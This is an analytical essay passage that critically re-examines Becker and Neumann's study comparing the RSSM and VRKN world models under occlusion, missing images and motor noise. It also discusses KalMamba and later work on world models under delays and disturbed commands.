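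An average over tasks can hide opposite effects. If noise widens an agent's lead by 150 points in a task with a cliff and narrows it by 150 in a smooth task, the average change is zero, even though noise mattered in both. Kleuker and colleagues reported results separately for tasks with continuous and discrete actions, and found an improvement over SAC only in the continuous ones. A natural way to group noisy tasks is by whether the noise changes the best action, provided the tester assigns the tasks to groups before running the agents.

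## One published study checked step by step

The ball-and-cup experiment described earlier comes from a 2022 study by Becker and Neumann. The study suits a close check because they predicted which of two agents would cope better with uncertainty, explained why, and published average scores with standard errors for every task. It uses early versions of PlaNet and Dreamer, which newer ones have since replaced. The RSSM is still widely used, however, and *Biased Dreams*, presented in August 2026, calls it a dominant architecture among world models that predict latent states.

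### Why a model that cannot revise the past sees too much randomness

Becker and Neumann illustrate their argument with a story. Someone holding a box says it contains a hamster, and the listener believes it. Then the box opens and a cat jumps out. A sensible listener revises the earlier belief and concludes that it was a cat all along, but a listener who can't revise past beliefs has to conclude that a hamster turned into a cat.

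If 10 of 100 people with boxes lie in this way, the second listener concludes that 10 per cent of hamsters turn into cats. This gives the right answer for the next closed box, since a cat will come out of one box in ten. But the listener will also expect a hamster in plain view to become a cat with probability 0.1, when the true probability is zero.

The RSSM learns under a similar restriction. Let zₜ be the model's internal state at step t, oₜ the observation and aₜ the action. When the model trains on a recorded episode, it infers each state from

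q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

which is filtering. The exact belief about zₜ, given zₜ₋₁, would also depend on all later observations and actions. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the recorded observations. The distance between the bound and the true value is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the inferred beliefs and the exact ones. Because the RSSM ignores later observations, this distance generally can't shrink to zero, even in a linear system with Gaussian noise.

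At each step, the bound contains a term for how well the model reconstructs the observation, minus a penalty:

KL[ q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ]

The penalty compares the state inferred using the new observation oₜ with the state that the transition model p predicted without it. It is averaged over guesses of zₜ₋₁ made before oₜ arrived, including guesses that oₜ makes implausible. The transition model therefore has to give the new state a reasonable probability even when it starts from a bad guess, which it does by predicting a wider spread of states.

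Becker and Neumann tested this in a simple system with a known answer. The system has no actions, and its state of four numbers follows a slightly damped oscillation, with a random disturbance of variance 0.01 at each step and a measurement error of variance 0.025. Each method had to learn the transition rule and its variance from 1,000 sequences of 50 steps. With smoothing, the learned variance matched the true 0.01. The RSSM's objective gave a variance that was much too large and a transition rule about ten times further from the true one than smoothing did. The result was the same whether the smoothing used exact formulas or a neural network, so the cause was the training objective, not the type of network.

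A one-dimensional version shows roughly how large the error is. Suppose a quantity drifts at random with variance 0.01 per step, and a sensor measures it with error variance 0.025. If q is a normal distribution centred between the previous sampled state and the new reading, the RSSM's objective is highest when the transition variance is about 0.026, or 2.6 times the true value.

Karamzade and colleagues use an RSSM in their agent for delayed observations and accept that the RSSM's bound is not tight. They defend the design on the grounds that an agent has to filter when it acts, but that doesn't explain why it should also filter when it learns from complete recordings. Zidan and colleagues still present the RSSM's inferred state as a belief that allows "principled uncertainty-aware planning". The linear test is a reason to measure the spread of that belief before relying on it.

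The test leaves out the RSSM's deterministic memory, which Becker and Neumann set aside as irrelevant to the argument. The memory doesn't let the model revise past states, so the restriction remains, but the size of the error in a full RSSM is an open question.

### The model with smoothing

Becker and Neumann's alternative is the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network, or VRKN. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers and a variance for each number. The variances indicate how much to trust the image. The model uses a Kalman update to combine the numbers and variances with its prediction. Its transition rule is linear in the state, but a neural network computes new coefficients at every step, so the model can follow nonlinear motion.

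In training, a backward pass through the episode then revises every earlier belief using later images. The pass uses fixed formulas with no learned parameters, so the smoothed beliefs can be good only if the filtered ones are. This matters because the agent has only the filtered beliefs when it acts.

The VRKN also uses dropout, at a rate of 10 per cent in parts of the transition network, to represent epistemic uncertainty. Becker and Neumann think the RSSM's exaggerated randomness makes it less likely to be overconfident in situations that were rare in its training data. They added dropout because smoothing could remove this protection along with the exaggeration.

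They tested this idea on the standard tasks, without added noise. The table gives averages of the paper's final scores for eight tasks with Dreamer agents and six with PlaNet agents.

| Model | Smoothing in training | Dropout | Dreamer | PlaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSSM | No | No | 695 | 772 |
| RSSM | No | Yes | 692 | 775 |
| RSSM | Yes | No | 578 | 574 |
| RSSM | Yes | Yes | 603 | 583 |
| VRKN | Yes | No | 524 | 701 |
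| VRKN | Yes | Yes | 715 | 762 |

Smoothing made the RSSM worse, as the idea predicts, but there is a simpler explanation. Becker and Neumann added smoothing by placing a second recurrent network before the RSSM to read the images backwards from the end of the sequence. When the agent acts, this network receives only the current image. In training, that happens only at the last of 50 steps, so the model has little training in the conditions under which the agent acts. Becker and Neumann themselves suspect that the extra network is a poor design.

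The last two rows are better evidence. Dropout raised the VRKN's average with Dreamer by 191 points, about seven standard errors, and brought it level with the RSSM. So the VRKN clearly needs some form of regularisation. The RSSM plausibly gets its own from exaggerated randomness, but these scores don't show that directly. HKHLR, a German organisation for high-performance computing, suggests in a project report on the VRKN that the random samples the RSSM draws during inference may also help the agent explore.

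### The modified tasks

To compare agents under uncertainty, Becker and Neumann ran only Dreamer agents on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Each episode has 1,000 steps and a maximum return of 1,000. They added Gaussian noise to the commands, which lie between −1 and 1.

| Task | Standard deviation of the motor noise | Fast sensors measure | Only the images show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 0.2 | Joint positions | Position and orientation of the body |
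| Walker Walk | 0.2 | Orientation of the body parts | Height of the centre of mass |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.3 | Position of the cart | Angle of the pole |
| Cup Catch | 0.3 | Position of the cup | Position of the ball |

Only one of the three tests uses the fast sensors. In the occlusion test, the agent gets an image at every step, but either slowly drifting discs or walls that slide across the scene cover part of it. Each wall is between half the image's width and its full width. In the missing-image test, the agent gets only every fourth to eighth image, as in the opening example. The fusion test keeps this slow camera and adds the fast sensors, which at every step report positions but not velocities.

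Becker and Neumann ran the missing-image and fusion tests with and without motor noise. They trained each agent for a million steps with 10 seeds per task, or 20 in the occlusion test. The final score is the average over the last 100,000 steps of training. They do not say how the simulator clips noisy commands or whether it draws new noise when it repeats an action, so the effective strength of the noise is uncertain.

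In the occlusion test, the models learned to reconstruct only the visible pixels, which requires a mask that marks the covered ones. Becker and Neumann concede that a real robot would rarely have such a mask. But both agents had one, so the comparison between them is still fair.

### The scores

The VRKN led by an average of 47 points with disc occlusions (standard error 23) and 67 points with wall occlusions (standard error 15). The walls hide the same area for longer, so a larger lead there is consistent with the VRKN maintaining better beliefs, but the difference between the two leads is too small to establish this.

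Becker and Neumann also compared images that the two models reconstructed from their beliefs. In a sequence from Cup Catch, the VRKN placed the ball correctly behind the discs, while the RSSM often failed to, even though part of the ball was visible in most frames. In another sequence, which began with both the ball and the cup covered, the RSSM's reconstruction showed movements without visual evidence. Although these are only a few selected examples, they are the most direct look at the models' beliefs in the control tasks, and the models differed much more in reconstruction quality than in score. Becker and Neumann attribute this to objective mismatch, meaning that the model is trained to predict observations, while the agent needs only the information that helps it earn reward.

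The next table gives the average scores with missing images, with their standard errors.

| Task | VRKN, no motor noise | RSSM, no motor noise | VRKN, motor noise | RSSM, motor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 480 ± 39 | 385 ± 34 | 431 ± 19 | 302 ± 20 |
| Walker Walk | 296 ± 41 | 139 ± 22 | 331 ± 31 | 117 ± 13 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 590 ± 91 | 429 ± 59 | 595 ± 22 | 558 ± 58 |
| Cup Catch | 806 ± 75 | 634 ± 140 | 633 ± 64 | 203 ± 32 |
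| Average | 543 | 397 | 497 | 295 |

The fusion test gave these scores.

| Task | VRKN, no motor noise | RSSM, no motor noise | VRKN, motor noise | RSSM, motor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 629 ± 10 | 578 ± 26 | 595 ± 14 | 481 ± 19 |
| Walker Walk | 747 ± 60 | 733 ± 71 | 663 ± 68 | 635 ± 68 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 691 ± 52 | 441 ± 36 | 546 ± 64 | 354 ± 51 |
| Cup Catch | 886 ± 17 | 797 ± 66 | 810 ± 69 | 478 ± 61 |
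| Average | 738 | 637 | 653 | 487 |

The VRKN has the higher average in all 16 comparisons. With missing images and motor noise, it leads by 202 points with a standard error of about 26, a difference far too large to be chance. In the unmodified versions of the same four tasks, the two agents scored almost the same, at 887 and 885. Withholding images therefore opened a gap, although both agents scored near the maximum in the unmodified tasks, where a difference is hard to see.

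Becker and Neumann conclude from the fusion test that the VRKN makes better use of all the available information, but the scores don't show that it makes better use of the fast sensors in particular. Without motor noise, adding these sensors raised the RSSM's average by 240 points and the VRKN's by 195. With noise, the gains were 192 and 156. The VRKN's lead in the fusion test could therefore be the lead it already had with the slow camera alone, somewhat reduced because the fast sensors make the images less important.

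### Whether noise widens the gap

If the VRKN performs better because it estimates randomness better, as the paper argues, its lead should grow when there is more randomness. Becker and Neumann report that it did, describing the improvement with missing images as "more significant with transition noise".

The average lead did grow, from 146 to 202 points. But the growth is a difference between two differences, and the errors of all four averages contribute to it. If all the runs are independent, its standard error is

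√(51² + 26²) ≈ 58

where 51 and 26 are the standard errors of the lead without and with noise. A growth of 56 with a standard error of 58 is compatible with no effect. The 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 56 points to a rise of about 169.

| Test | Lead without noise | Lead with noise | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing images | 146 ± 51 | 202 ± 26 | 56 ± 58 |
| Missing images, without Cup Catch | 137 ± 43 | 127 ± 25 | −11 ± 50 |
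| Fusion | 101 ± 34 | 166 ± 40 | 66 ± 52 |
| Fusion, without Cup Catch | 105 ± 39 | 111 ± 43 | 6 ± 58 |

Differences of one point are due to rounding. Averaged over the two tests, the lead grows by 61 points with a standard error of 39, which is still not significant. The estimates from both tests depend almost entirely on Cup Catch. Without it, the lead shrinks slightly in one test and hardly changes in the other.

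In Cup Catch, noise widened the lead by about 257 points with missing images and 243 in the fusion test. Together these increases are about 2.4 standard errors from zero, which would be significant if Cup Catch had been the only task. But it was singled out after seeing the results for all four, and correcting for four comparisons raises the probability of such a result by chance to about 7 per cent. One reason to take the result seriously is that the ball swings freely at the end of its string and appears only in the images, so motor noise makes an important hidden object harder to predict. However, the same could be said of the pole in Cartpole Swingup, where the lead shrank in both tests.

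Much of the uncertainty comes from one cell of the first table, the RSSM's average in Cup Catch without motor noise. Its standard error is 140, which implies a standard deviation of 443 between seeds. Three runs that scored nothing and seven that scored about 905 would give almost exactly this average and spread. With noise, the standard deviation was only about 100. So noise may have turned a task that most runs mastered and a few never learned into one that every run did badly on, rather than lowering all the runs' scores by a similar amount. A plot of the individual seeds would show whether this happened.

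Some averages rose when Becker and Neumann added noise. The RSSM gained 128 points in Cartpole Swingup with missing images, and the VRKN gained 35 in Walker Walk. Neither rise is significant by itself, though other tests have found that noise can help an agent explore. Either way, the RSSM's rise accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the VRKN's lead in Cartpole Swingup, so it strongly affects a comparison with only four tasks. In Walker Walk, the RSSM's score had little room to fall. It was only 139 without noise, close to the 96 scored in the occlusion test by an agent trained only to predict rewards.

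Becker and Neumann say they base their conclusions on the interquartile means in their main charts, not on the averages for each task. The interquartile mean would discard most of the failed runs, so it could give the RSSM a better score without noise and show a larger growth in the lead than the averages do. That growth would still need its own confidence interval, because separate intervals for each noise level don't test whether noise changed the lead.

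A new experiment with the same spread would need about 80 seeds for each combination of agent, task and noise level to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 56-point increase. This would take about 1,280 training runs, compared with the original 160. Testing several noise levels would probably be a better use of those runs.

### What else could explain the VRKN's lead

The VRKN's lead under noise is real, but the two agents differ in more than how they infer past states. The most important other difference is that the VRKN used dropout in all the modified tasks and the RSSM did not. Becker and Neumann can reasonably reply that dropout had made no difference to the RSSM's average in the standard tasks. But an agent that sees only one image in six has much less to learn from, which makes overfitting more likely and regularisation more useful. Running the RSSM with dropout and the VRKN without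 it in the modified tasks would have shown whether dropout explains the lead.

The loss functions also differ, with errors in predicted reward counting ten times as much for the VRKN as for the RSSM. Becker and Neumann explain that each model did better with its own weight, and using separate weights is fairer than forcing one on both. Still, a larger weight on reward may lead a model to learn more about the ball and less about the background, however it represents randomness. If they chose the weights in the standard tasks, a different weight might also work better for the RSSM when images are missing.

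The models also differ in the range of noise they can predict. The VRKN's network confines its transition noise to between 0.001 and 0.1, in the units of its internal state. This limit could prevent a large overestimate, with or without smoothing.

The VRKN's lead almost certainly does not come from its ability to skip the Kalman update when an image is missing. The RSSM cannot skip updates this way and has to learn from the validity flag that a placeholder contains no information. Becker and Neumann therefore also tested a VRKN that received the flag in the same way as the RSSM. It averaged 581 without noise and 536 with it, higher than the original version's 543 and 497.

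The study included no oracle agent, so the VRKN's 497 points with missing images and noise could be close to the best possible score or far below it. The VRKN averaged 653 in the fusion test, but this shows only that better sensors allow higher scores.

The most serious gap is that nobody measured how much randomness the models predicted in the control tasks. The linear test shows that the RSSM's objective leads it to overestimate randomness in that system, and the control tests show that the RSSM scores lower. Connecting the two results would require showing that the RSSM's predictions are also too wide in a control task such as Cup Catch, and that this lowers its score. Scores are worth reporting because accurate predictions don't guarantee a good agent, but scores can't confirm Becker and Neumann's explanation, which is about predictions.

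The VRKN led by 146 points even without motor noise, when the simulator is deterministic and a sufficiently good model could predict the ball's path from one image to the next. Smoothing may help by assigning errors to the right steps. Suppose a cart is 0.8 units from its predicted position after eight steps without an image. A model that can't revise its earlier estimates has to treat this as a single jump of 0.8, while smoothing can spread it as 0.1 per step. A model with smoothing could therefore learn the non-random motion better from few images. This would be a real advantage, but in learning from incomplete data more than in coping with chance.

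The simplest way to separate these explanations would be to train two VRKNs, one with smoothing and one with filtering, that differ only in the backward pass and share the same dropout and loss weights. If the smoothing model did better in the noisy tasks and the filtering model also predicted too much randomness, that would strongly support Becker and Neumann's account.

### KalMamba

Two years later, the same authors and a third colleague presented a faster relative of the VRKN in *KalMamba* (Becker, Freymuth and Neumann, 2024). The VRKN has to process a sequence one step at a time because the coefficients of each transition depend on the previous belief. KalMamba calculates all the coefficients in advance with Mamba, a sequence model that can process many steps in parallel, and then runs the Kalman filter and the smoothing pass in parallel too.

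The comparison is better controlled than the earlier one in some respects. All the models share the same code, and the same learning algorithm, SAC, trains a policy on the state that each model infers, so differences in score can no longer come from training policies on imagined sequences of different quality. The policies of KalMamba and the VRKN receive only the mean of the belief, not its uncertainty. If they do better under noise, the reason must be a better estimate of the state.

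The four tasks were one pole swing-up, two with the two-legged walker and one with a four-legged robot. Becker and colleagues replaced the images with direct measurements and added noise to both the measurements and the commands. The environment adds the command noise internally, so neither the model nor the policy receives the executed action. Becker and colleagues write the noise as N(0, 0.3), where 0.3 could be either the standard deviation or the variance, which would make the standard deviation about 0.55.

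SAC without a world model failed in these tasks. The RSSM did better, and the VRKN and KalMamba did clearly better than the RSSM. KalMamba at least matched the RSSM in each of the four tasks, and did worse than the VRKN only in swinging up the pole.

In the standard tasks with images, by contrast, KalMamba had been slightly worse than the RSSM. This reversal is what one would expect if smoothing helps only under uncertainty. But the noisy tasks also use measurements instead of images, and KalMamba might have beaten the RSSM on measurements even without noise. Running both models on noise-free measurements would have been an easy way to check.

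Dropout could also explain this result. Both smoothing models use it, and KalMamba was tested without it only on the noise-free images, where dropout raised the score. The experiment is also small, with four seeds per task, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge. It confirms that this family of models does well under noise but doesn't isolate the cause any better than the first study did.

A ranking of world models under noise can depend on the length of the training sequences, a setting unrelated to how the models represent uncertainty. The main comparison used sequences of 32 steps. When Becker and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 256 steps in one noisy walking task, KalMamba improved slightly, while the RSSM and the VRKN got worse. After 24 hours with the longest sequences, the VRKN had completed only 650,000 of its million steps.

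Becker's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic World and Behavior Models for Embodied Agents* (2025), includes both studies and repeats the original explanation that the RSSM systematically overestimates aleatoric uncertainty and that this harms it when accurate estimates matter. Another chapter returns to the RSSM, combining images with readings from a robot's own joint sensors in seven control tasks and using a different training loss for each type of input. The model reconstructs the joint readings but only has to match each image to its internal state, so it can ignore irrelevant visual detail.

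With occluded images, the best agent of this kind earned about 750 points, while no agent that used only one of the two sources earned more than 200. These scores can't be compared with those from 2022, because the chapter uses different tasks and does not include the VRKN. Still, an RSSM can evidently do well with occluded images when it has a suitable loss and a second source of information. The choice of loss may matter as much as the choice between filtering and smoothing.

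### Evidence from other researchers

Luis and colleagues provide a different kind of support, with a Kalman filter layer that improved scores in noisy control tasks. They left out world models and their training losses to see what probabilistic inference contributes by itself. Their results suggest that a Kalman update is useful under noise. The results can't show that smoothing is useful or that an RSSM expects too much randomness, because the layer filters rather than smooths and learns only from reward.

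Newer tests of Dreamer agents, including STORI, have mostly used other kinds of disturbance. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (2026) tests an agent called CausalDreamer in DeepMind Control tasks, delaying each observation at random by one to five steps. The agent receives joint angles and velocities instead of images, so it has to predict forward from old readings but does not have to find hidden objects in a picture.

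In *Mind the Execution Gap*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for why world models fail when commands go wrong. They disrupted the link between agent and robot so that commands arrived late, out of order or not at all. DreamerV3 updates its internal state using the command it sent, even if the robot executed another, so it attributes the robot's movement to the wrong action. The model is wrong about which action was executed, rather than about what it observed.

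To test this, Wen and colleagues kept the recorded movements the same and changed only the action that the model received. With random delays, models trained on executed actions predicted better and earned more reward when they also received the executed action in the test. Receiving it did not consistently help models trained on the original commands. An input evidently has to mean the same thing in the test as it did in training.

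Motor noise creates the same mismatch in a milder form, because the executed action is the command plus a random error. In Becker and Neumann's tests, both models had to treat that error as unexplained movement. The mismatch can't explain the VRKN's lead unless it harms the RSSM more. A useful control experiment would be to retrain both models with the executed action as an input, so that the motor error no longer appeared as unexplained movement. If the VRKN's lead stayed the same, better handling of motor noise could not be its cause.

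Wen and colleagues also tested TD-MPC2, an agent that plans by simulating sequences of future actions. It kept 28 per cent of its normal return on average when its commands were disturbed. It kept 73 per cent when it sent its whole planned sequence in advance, so that the robot could continue if a later command failed to arrive. The world model was the same in both cases, so a large loss under disturbances can come from the connection between model and robot. A better estimate of uncertainty would not fix such a loss.

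*Dreaming the Unseen* (2026) includes a test that is closer to the missing-image experiment. Its robot-arm agent has a built-in world model, and the test replaces some or all of the real observations with states that this model predicts. On one set of manipulation tasks, the agent succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts with a tenth of the observations replaced, 89 per cent with half replaced, and 61 per cent with all replaced. For the agent to succeed that often on predicted states alone, the tasks must be quite predictable, so the agent misses little that it needs to see during a gap.

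On a second set of tasks, with a robot hand, replacing a tenth of the observations raised the success rate from 78 to 95 per cent. The paper suggests that the world model smooths out jerky movements. Losing information can't help in itself, so the agent must have used the real observations badly. If the test had started with a tenth of the observations missing, the 95 per cent success rate would have looked like excellent handling of uncertainty.

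*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends testing models separately from how well agents perform. It proposes comparing a model's internal state with the simulator's true state to see whether the model keeps track of an object hidden behind another and whether it can reconcile delayed observations. It also recommends measuring aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Becker and Neumann's code is public, so one could train a small network to predict the ball's position in Cup Catch from the internal states of the VRKN and the RSSM just before each new image. Comparing the spread of those predictions with the spread of positions in repeated simulations would test Becker and Neumann's explanation, which their scores could not do.
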